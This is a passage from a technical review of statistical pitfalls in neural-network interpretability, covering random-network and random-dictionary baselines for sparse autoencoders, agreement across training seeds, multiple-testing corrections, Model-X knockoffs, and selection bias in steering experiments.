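The effect is stronger when the texts form clusters. If recipes, legal notices and sports reports form separate clusters, one of them will usually lie farthest along any given direction and supply most of the top texts. If that cluster is recipes, the direction appears to encode recipes, although many other directions would also have recipes as their top texts.

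The apparent meaning of a direction can therefore change with the texts. A dataset without recipes would have some other cluster at the far end. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron could show a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of English. They recommend checking a label on several datasets, which would expose many false labels of this kind. The check is less useful if all the datasets contain the same clusters.

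### SAEs trained on networks with random weights

An SAE learns its directions from the activations, so random directions may be too weak a baseline for its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether SAEs need a trained network to produce latents with good descriptions. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each. They used Llama-3.1-70B to write and score descriptions for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE.

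The fuzzing curves for the trained and randomized networks were similar at every model size, whereas a control with noise in place of the word embeddings scored at chance. Heap and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, also printed detailed results for 16 latents from each version of the largest model. These are their averages:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | What differs from the trained model | Fuzzing AUROC | Token entropy |
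|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Step 0 | The model's original weights, before any training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| All weights re-randomized | Random weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| All but the embeddings re-randomized | The same, but with the trained word embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token occurs | 0.49 | 0.54 |

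With only 16 latents, the average for the trained model has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small differences among the first four AUROCs mean little.

The noise control helps explain the similar scores. It keeps all the trained weights, but a token gets a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently. In the randomized networks, each token always has the same vector, so a latent can respond to one token and get an accurate description even if the network has learned nothing. For example, a latent in layer 24 of a fully re-randomized network fired on "vegetables", and its description scored 0.960.

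Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens in its top texts, and it is 0 if the latent fires on a single token. In the trained model, the entropy of the printed latents averaged 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. It stayed low in the randomized networks, where none of the 48 latents had an entropy above 0.4, compared with nine of the 16 in the trained model.

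The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful. The distinctive latents in the trained model had both high entropy and descriptions that scored well. One in layer 20 responded to the beginnings of many surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Its entropy was 0.64 and its description scored 0.90. In the randomized networks, descriptions tended to score worse as entropy rose.

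This suggests a better null for individual labels, in which a researcher compares each latent from the trained network with latents of similar entropy from randomized networks, instead of comparing two averages. The surname latent would probably stand out, while a latent for "vegetables" would not. If randomized networks produce too few high-entropy latents to compare, that shortage is also evidence that training made a difference.

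SAEs also reconstructed activations from randomized and trained networks about equally well, so reconstruction quality, like description scores, did not separate the two. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already be a sparse sum of features. If an input vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse z. In their toy experiments, small random networks also made ordinary Gaussian data easier to reconstruct sparsely, so some of the sparsity may come from the architecture. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

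### Two replies to the random-network result

Some interpretability researchers replied that the scoring procedure was largely responsible. Latents that fire on one token are the easiest to describe, and randomized networks produce many of them. In 2023, Anthropic had trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights and also found many single-token latents, but its researchers could not make sense of most of the others.

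Heap and colleagues' own examples support this reply and suggest that the scores can be misleading even for simple latents. One latent from a fully re-randomized network fired on the fragment "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "Parcourez". Llama described it as responding to "polite expressions of gratitude", yet this description scored 0.946. This may be because the scoring model receives several examples together and can detect the repeated marking of "cou" regardless of the description.

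Intruder detection would avoid the bad description, but it would still favour single-token latents, because a judge who sees "vegetables" marked in four texts and an unrelated word in the fifth will easily find the intruder. A random-network null is therefore still needed when the description is removed.

The other reply is that an SAE trained on a random network may recover real structure in the data. Words have uneven frequencies and occur in predictable combinations, and a random network passes some of this information on. This explanation seems right for latents that respond to a particular word, but it does not support the claim that an SAE reveals what a trained network has learned, because the same structure was available before the network was trained.

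Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average description score is not evidence of learned computation. They do not argue, as critics of SAEs sometimes claim, that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks, and the entropy results suggest that training does produce more abstract latents.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the dictionary. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2,304 coordinates at that layer. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active at a time. They compared a normal SAE with three restricted versions:

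- **Frozen Decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, still learns.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change. The firing thresholds and the latents' directions still learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The encoder learns freely. The directions start at random and can also learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

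Every SAE was scored on four tests. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The description score is how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts, from a latent's description, which of 100 texts activate it. The probing test picks the latent that best separates positive from negative examples of a concept and trains a probe on that latent alone. The causal editing test swaps latent activations between two inputs. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. This test's score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving other facts.

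These are the results for BatchTopK, one of the standard SAE designs, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a single run, descriptions scored 0.90 on average for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7, so its average was at most about 0.79, even if all of those had perfect scores.

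According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing score is the Frozen Decoder's, and the other two are the Soft-Frozen Decoder's. No single baseline came this close on all three tests, and only the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which could still adjust its directions, did so on descriptions and editing.

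Reconstruction clearly separates the strict baselines from the trained SAE. The Frozen Decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained when its random directions had the same covariance as the activations, and 57% when they were isotropic. The trained SAE left 15% unexplained. Without the baseline, a reader might take an explained variance of 0.57 for a sign of partial success, even though random directions with matched covariance achieve it.

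How strict a baseline is also depends on the test. Descriptions and probes use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the Frozen Decoder's encoder is free to learn. Its good probing score is therefore weak evidence of what a random dictionary can do. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer null for these two tests, and the trained SAE outperformed it by 0.083 on probing and by at least about 0.11 on descriptions. But the Frozen Encoder's probing accuracy of 0.638 was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among 73,728 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept to some extent.

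The causal editing score should be measured from about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that does nothing preserves every other fact and should score about 0.5. One restricted SAE on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder in the table achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement, and the Frozen Encoder achieved nearly two thirds.

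In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, against 0.48 to 0.50 for the strict baselines. The trained SAEs barely improved on doing nothing, so the test had no working positive control at these layers, and the small gaps are poor evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the trained SAEs with the baselines across two models, three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so the remaining ones do not show that the baselines are equal to the trained SAEs. For example, the Frozen Decoder's probing accuracy in the table is 0.029 below the trained SAE's, but with the observed variation between runs, a gap smaller than about 0.04 could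 not have reached significance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. Scores changed when Chanin re-evaluated the same SAE with a new random seed, and many metrics were poor at telling better SAEs from worse ones. A gap of two or three points on one metric is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

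### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some latent was above 0.8. A feature's best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.4.

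When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Two other designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, did similarly badly. TopK, which forces the same number of latents to be active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The other designs had learned different dictionaries that reconstructed the data fairly well.

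In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore have a good overall score and still miss a rare concept, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find one.

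The experiment proves that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, but its percentages may not apply to language models. Its features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where restricted versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained version.

### How far a direction can turn at cosine 0.8

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues nonetheless interpret the decoder as a nearly random dictionary, and Shi and colleagues likewise describe its directions as barely moving.

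Let s be a latent's starting direction and f the direction of a feature, with s and f perpendicular. Training could move the latent to

w = 0.8s + 0.6f.

This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with s, which satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 with f. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021, so a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from zero. Every latent in the Soft-Frozen Decoder can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

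A group of latents can align with f more closely than a single latent can. Suppose five latents with unrelated starting directions all turn towards f in this way and fire together with equal strength. Their sum contains 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of f. The five starting components partly cancel, leaving a remainder of length 0.8 × √5, or about 1.8. The cosine of the sum with f is therefore 3/√(3² + 1.8²), or about 0.86. With about 160 latents active at a time, the SAE can form many such combinations.

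Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents could match a given feature exactly. A latent could do so only if its random starting direction already had a cosine of 0.8 with the feature. But a latent can be useful without an exact match, and the calculation does not rule out latents reaching a cosine of 0.6 with the feature.

Results with tighter constraints suggest that this limited movement matters. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowers the greatest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. When the decoder used isotropic random directions that could not move, these values were 0.430 and 0.562. Allowing turns of up to 18 degrees therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the fully random decoder. Probing accuracy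 hardly changed, as expected, because probing uses only the encoder's output.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder shows that an SAE can score well even if none of its directions closely matches a feature. This is a problem for researchers who treat each latent's direction as the exact direction of a concept. Normal SAEs may also work partly in this way. In one JumpReLU run, reconstruction was close to its final quality after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their starting points. However, the Soft-Frozen Decoder involves some learning, so an SAE that only matches its score may still have learned something.

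### Randomizing the network or the dictionary

Heap and colleagues trained a normal SAE on a randomized network, while Korznikov and colleagues trained a restricted SAE on a normal network. These nulls test different claims, and an SAE can pass one and fail the other.

If an SAE scores no better on a trained network than on a random one, the score is not evidence that the network learned the features, though the SAE may still have learned a great deal about the text. If a normal SAE scores no better than one with random parts, the score is not evidence that training the dictionary found better latents. The network may still have learned the concepts, since even a random dictionary can pick up information that is easy to read from the network's activations.

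A study could combine the two nulls by scoring normal and restricted SAEs on both trained and randomized networks. This would show whether the effect of training the network depends on the dictionary, which neither null can show alone. Suppose a normal SAE scored 0.90 on the trained network and 0.87 on the random one, while a Frozen Encoder scored 0.75 and 0.60. Training the dictionary would then matter a lot, and training the network would matter mainly when the dictionary was poor.

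Comparisons with either null usually use averages over 100 or 200 latents, so they cannot confirm or refute the label of a particular latent. A dictionary could beat every baseline on average and still contain many mislabelled latents. Even a correct description only predicts when a latent fires, so finding out whether the latent affects the model's output requires an intervention such as ablation.

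### Agreement between training seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts should find many of the same directions if their features belong to the network, but they often do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Chance cannot explain even this overlap, because the best match for a direction among 131,000 random ones in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But a label for one of the other 70% describes a latent that another run would probably not have produced.

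Researchers often summarize the agreement between two dictionaries by finding each latent's best match in the other dictionary and averaging the cosines. This average is well above zero even for two random dictionaries, and it rises with the number of latents. Liu (*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, ICML 2026) calculated the expected average for random dictionaries, and simulations agreed with it to within 0.03%.

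Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by about the 20th pass through the data, when agreement between seeds was still no better than random. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. A researcher who stopped training around the 20th pass would have labelled directions that depended almost entirely on the random start. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same problem when training time is limited, with agreement within 1.5% of the random value even though reconstruction appeared to have converged.

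In Pythia-410M, longer training raised agreement to between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random value. This ratio is higher than the small transformer's, but the two are not comparable because the highest possible ratio depends on the random value. A cosine cannot exceed 1, and random agreement in the small transformer was about 0.30, so its ratio could be at most 3.3. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, random agreement would be about 0.13 and the highest possible ratio nearly 8. A ratio of 4.5 would then mean an average cosine of about 0.57, which is lower than the small transformer's 0.73. Researchers should report the cosine and its null value as well as the ratio.

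The same comparison could show how much the Soft-Frozen Decoder learns. If latents in two runs turned towards the same features from unrelated starting directions, matching latents would have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the runs only made good use of random directions, the best matches would stay near the random value, about 0.1 for a dictionary of that size. The runs would need different starting directions, because latents that share one could have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without having learned anything in common.

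Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds can also reveal differences that description scores miss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that this agreement sharply separates SAEs trained on GPT-2 from SAEs trained on a randomized GPT-2. But agreement also depends on the type of SAE. In the same study, SAEs with a penalty on total activation produced almost no unstable latents, yet they reconstructed activations much worse than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. A training method can therefore produce similar latents with every seed because it favours certain solutions, whether or not the network uses those directions.

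## Multiple testing and selection when thousands of features are searched

Researchers looking for sentiment in an SAE usually search all its latents rather than test one chosen in advance. The usual method is to average each latent's activation over positive reviews and over negative reviews, then keep the latents whose two averages differ most. With 32,768 latents, some of these differences will be large by chance.

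Suppose a researcher tests each of 32,768 latents for a relationship to sentiment at p < 0.05, and none of them is related to it. About 1,638 latents will still pass (0.05 × 32,768). A report of 1,700 sentiment latents would therefore be close to what shuffled labels produce, and the best hundred could look very convincing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. Each unrelated latent then has at most that probability of passing. These probabilities add up to no more than 0.05, so the FWER stays at or below 5% even if the latents are correlated.

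A permutation test needs about 655,000 shuffles to reach this threshold, since the smallest p-value it can give with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). When the statistic is a difference of averages, a single GPU could do the arithmetic for 1,000 reviews in minutes, because each shuffle of the labels can be used for all the latents and the activations stay the same. The test would be impractical if each draw from the null required training a new SAE.

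The number of labelled texts also limits which latents can pass. With 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, a latent must fire on at least 21 reviews. If it fired on only 20, all with the same label, the p-value would be 0.0000016, which is too high after correction for multiple testing. Many latents fire on fewer than 2% of texts, and highly specific latents are likely to be among them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 latents of GPT-2 small for differences between sentences the model completed correctly and sentences it did not. It used Holm's correction, which tests the smallest p-value at 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next at 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Holm's correction never declares fewer findings than Bonferroni's, but it gains little with so many tests, since the threshold is only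 0.4% looser after 100 significant results. The paper used a strict correction because its next step was to compare each significant latent with its published description by hand.

### Benjamini-Hochberg on ten p-values

A researcher who wants a list of candidates may accept a few false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps their expected share, the false discovery rate (FDR), at or below a chosen level q. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and counts every result up to that rank as a discovery.

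Here are ten invented p-values with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
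| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

The largest rank that passes the Benjamini-Hochberg limit is 5, so the procedure counts the first five results as findings. This includes the third, even though its p-value of 0.017 exceeds its own limit of 0.015. Without a correction, six results would count as findings at 0.05, and with Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005, only two would.

The limits come from estimating what share of the accepted results are false positives. If all ten null hypotheses were true, a cutoff of 0.022 would let through 10 × 0.022 = 0.22 false positives on average. Five p-values fall at or below that cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.22/5, or 4.4%.

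The cutoff rises with the number of latents the procedure declares significant. If it declares 100 of the 32,768 significant, the cutoff can be as high as 0.00015, a hundred times Bonferroni's, and about 6,500 shuffles are enough to produce a p-value that small. On average, about five of those 100 latents would be false positives.

Those five are unlikely to be the latents with the smallest p-values. False positives concentrate near the cutoff, so a latent that barely passes may have a much higher than 5% chance of being a false positive. A researcher who writes a paper about one such latent cannot quote the list's FDR as that latent's error rate.

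### Correlated latents and the maximum statistic

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR if the p-values are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. SAE latents are not independent, because several may respond to the same word, such as "awful", and in a TopK dictionary one latent's activation can push another out of the top k.

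Correlation also makes false positives occur in groups. If 50 latents fire on almost the same tokens, and those tokens are by chance more common in the positive reviews, all 50 can become significant together. The average number of false positives does not change, but most analyses will have fewer than the average and a few will have many more.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli version controls the FDR under any kind of dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,768. Only the first finding in the table survives. The divisor doesn't depend on the actual correlations, so the procedure is much stricter than necessary if they are harmless.

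A permutation test of the maximum statistic does use them:

1. Compute the statistic for every latent with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, keeping each text's activations together, and recompute all the statistics.
3. Record only the largest one.
4. Repeat this many times and declare every latent whose real statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

This controls the FWER, and brain imaging researchers use the same idea for cluster sizes. Correlated latents tend to reach high values in the same shuffles, so they raise the threshold less than the same number of independent latents would. The test also needs far fewer shuffles, because with 999 a corrected p-value can be as low as 0.001 no matter how large the dictionary is.

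*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied this test to the difference in average activation between two sets of prompts. The largest real difference was 31.55. Across 200 random labellings, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. A different latent ranked first on the paper's combined score, with a difference of 11.87, also well above the paper's 95% null range of 0.60 to 3.34.

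The choice of statistic strongly affected the result. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation gave larger values under random labels than under the real ones. The paper attributes this to standard deviations that consist mostly of reconstruction noise. This is plausible, because dividing by a tiny number inflates a small difference. But raw differences favour latents with large activations, so a weak but reliable latent has little chance of exceeding the maximum.

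Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled units are interchangeable. Tokens from the same review share a topic and an author, so shuffling labels token by token would treat one long review as hundreds of independent observations. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, handles a similar problem by resampling whole proteins for its confidence intervals, or whole layers for one result pooled over 21 layers.

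The choice of correction may not matter when effects are very large. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of links within neural representations, found the same structures with every correction it tried, so it used the Bonferroni correction for its other experiments.

### Model-X knockoffs

The tests described so far examine one latent at a time. Suppose latent A fires on "awful" and latent B fires on exclamation marks, which angry reviewers use a lot. Both correlate with sentiment, so both will pass the tests with enough data. A researcher may want to know whether B still helps predict sentiment once A and all the other latents are known.

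The knockoff method tests whether the label depends on each latent given all the other latents, while controlling the FDR. The first version, in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), required a linear model with normally distributed noise and more observations than features. Candès and colleagues removed those restrictions with Model-X knockoffs, which allow the label to depend on the features in any way but require the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features. They used the method to reanalyse a genetic study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

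The method starts by making a fake copy, or knockoff, of every latent without looking at the labels. The copies have to be such that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. For normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance Σ, this is possible by drawing the knockoffs x̃ for an activation pattern x from

N((I − DΣ⁻¹)x, 2D − DΣ⁻¹D),

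where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that the researcher chooses within certain limits. Each knockoff then has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. The larger the entries of D, the less a knockoff resembles its own original, and the easier it is to tell which of the two carries the signal.

The next step is to fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs together. If β_j and β̃_j are the weights of latent j and its knockoff, a common statistic is

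W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.

If latent j is null, nothing distinguishes it from its knockoff, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many null latents have W ≥ t. The last step is to find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and select every latent with W ≥ t. For example, if 40 latents have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the ratio is 4/40, which is just low enough for q = 0.1.

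The method doesn't use p-values, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of shuffles. But because of the 1 in the numerator, at q = 0.1 it must select either at least ten latents or none. It therefore cannot find a concept that a single latent represents, which is the case SAE researchers most hope for.

### The 129 sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied Model-X knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. The labels came from 4,096 sentences in a standard set of film reviews. To estimate the covariance reliably, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. This screening did not use the labels, so it did not bias the test, but it discarded nearly all the rare latents.

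With q = 0.1, the method selected the 129 latents with W ≥ 0.158. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 latents had W ≤ −0.158. The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents encode sentiment and that 75% are "noise or spurious correlations".

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole analysis, so even with an FDR of 10%, more than 10% of Enkhbayar's 129 discoveries could be false. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% are false, which is stronger than the guarantee. A method that made no errors in nine analyses and selected only false latents in the tenth would have an FDR of 10%. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020) discuss this in *Derandomizing Knockoffs* and recommend methods whose share of false discoveries varies little around its average.

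Part of that variation comes from the random knockoffs. Ren and colleagues note that different draws on the same data can select overlapping but different sets of features, and Enkhbayar used one random seed. Ren and colleagues propose running the method many times and keeping the features selected in, for example, at least half the runs. This controls the expected number of false discoveries. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, combine the runs in a way that also keeps the FDR guarantee.

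The paper's model of the latents is more doubtful. The paper claims to make no assumption of normality, but it draws its knockoffs from a normal distribution, as its abstract acknowledges. One of the ten highest-ranked latents fires on only 5% of sentences and is zero on the rest. Its normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so anyone could tell the two apart without seeing a label. Swapping them would therefore change the joint distribution, so the proof of FDR control no longer applies.

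*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) shows that the FDR can rise above its target in such cases. In one simulation, each observation gives the same random value to 30 of 100 variables and zero to the rest, much as a group of latents might fire together on one kind of text. Knockoffs that matched only the covariance failed to hold the FDR at 10%. They also failed for variables with many extreme values. But on real HIV data, where each variable records whether a mutation is present, the same knockoffs exceeded the target only slightly.

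Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the worst possible inflation of the FDR is proportional to the error in modelling each feature given the others. This is encouraging for language models because estimating the distribution of the latents takes no labels. A researcher could run the network on millions of unlabelled sentences instead of 4,096, and fit a model that allows for zeros. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds knockoffs in this way for biological counts, which also contain many zeros.

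*Deep Knockoffs* also describes a direct check of the FDR. The researcher keeps the real activations, invents labels that depend on 30 known latents, and runs the whole procedure many times. Because the relevant latents are known, the researcher can calculate what share of the selected latents are false discoveries. Enkhbayar does not report this check, so the true FDR of the 129 latents could be near 10% or well above it.

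Even if the knockoffs were perfect, it would not follow that the other 75% of latents are noise, because a latent can be related to sentiment and still not be selected. Two latents that both respond to "wonderful" can each be null by the method's definition, because neither adds information about sentiment once the other is known. A latent with a weak effect can also miss the threshold when there is too little data.

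The published statistics suggest that some of the unselected latents carry information. If all 383 were null, their average W should be slightly below zero, because selection removed the high values. The average was 0.011, more than two standard errors above zero if the latents are roughly independent.

Null latents should have negative values of W half the time, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors. Enkhbayar also treats the most negative values as a sign of misleading latents that capture spurious patterns, but the five most negative latents are probably just the ones whose knockoffs happened to outscore them by the most.

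The paper's measures of separation are circular because it selects latents by W and then compares them with the rest on W. The selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, with a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79. Selecting the top quarter of normal noise would give a ratio of 2.0 and a standardized difference of 2.7 by the same formula. The reported ratio is higher than noise would produce, but the standardized difference is lower, so it is not evidence of signal.

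### Searching neurons and concepts together

Searching over concepts as well as features multiplies the number of tests. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for neurons that respond to only one concept, like the hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency department records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Its 2,304 neurons and up to 24 broad diagnostic categories gave up to 55,296 pairs.

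For each category, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. A neuron's surprisal for a category is −log(p), where p is the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for that category is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all categories, so a neuron that stood out for only one category would score 1.

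Knauer and Rodner computed one p-value from the surprisal and one from the selectivity, took the smaller, and multiplied it by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and C the number of categories. The best neuron-category pair was significant in two of the four prediction tasks. In the task of predicting transfer to intensive care, a neuron for congenital malformations had a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of 0.000002. No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, so they found no true grandmother cell.

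Only the selectivity could have produced these results. The p-value from the surprisal comes from a rank among N neurons, so it is at least 1/N. Multiplying it by 2NC gives at least 2C, which is always greater than 1 and so never significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines significance.

The p-value for selectivity assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different categories are independent, with an average of 1 each. The congenital malformation neuron had a surprisal of 6.13 for its category and only about 2.3 for all the others combined, so its selectivity is high partly because it ranked unusually low on everything else. A neuron whose activation hardly varies would also rank low, because it carries little information about any diagnosis, and a single high rank by chance on a rare diagnosis would make it look selective.

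Bonferroni's correction cannot fix a p-value that was already wrong. Shuffling the diagnostic records among the patients would avoid the assumption, because it preserves the neurons' activations and the correlations between diagnoses. Recording the highest selectivity in each shuffle would account for the search over all the pairs.

### Estimates after selection

Selecting the largest effects exaggerates them, in both networks and brain scans, and correcting for multiple tests does not prevent this. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the exaggeration in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, using neurons that seemed selective for one concept. They calculated d′, the difference between a neuron's average activation on texts with and without the concept, in standard deviations. The selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to find them and about 2 on held-out data,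 where the values for several concepts fell below those for meaningless pseudo-concepts.

Small samples make this exaggeration severe. Suppose a researcher compares ten texts that contain a concept with ten that do not, across 100,000 unrelated neurons with normally distributed activations. The best neuron will typically have a d′ of about 2.6, although its true value is zero.

The rule for ranking candidates can also determine what kind of neuron a study finds. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, the responses of the top neurons all rose or fell steadily. When they ranked them by how well a curve fitted, neurons that peaked at a middle value made up to 43% of the top 30, depending on the model. A study that used only the linear ranking could have reported, with a tiny corrected p-value,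 that language models have no neurons that peak at middle values.

In their main example, Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to steer towards a concept such as Paris, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They applied a raw steering vector at a fixed layer and strength and measured the probability of the target's first token. With this setup, the effect grew steadily with model size and looked like an ability that emerges with scale.

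The raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the length of the activations it was added to, so the treatment differed between models. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activations' length. They also changed the readout to compare words for the target with words for a control, such as Paris and Tokyo. At one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed their tests was now 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest, which looks more like a collapse than an emerging ability.

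Finally, they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using three quarters of 24 concepts, and scored the remaining quarter. They rotated the quarters so that each concept was tested once. The pass rates were then 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the units, the readout or the operating point (the layer and strength) removes the trend, but their breakdown supports only part of this. All four combinations they compared used the corrected readout, so they show that correcting the readout was enough, but not what correcting the units alone would have done. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was still 0.22, and its interval of −0.02 to 0.62 barely included zero. The data therefore leave open whether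 steering gets easier with size, but they are strong evidence that an analyst's choices can create or hide a trend.

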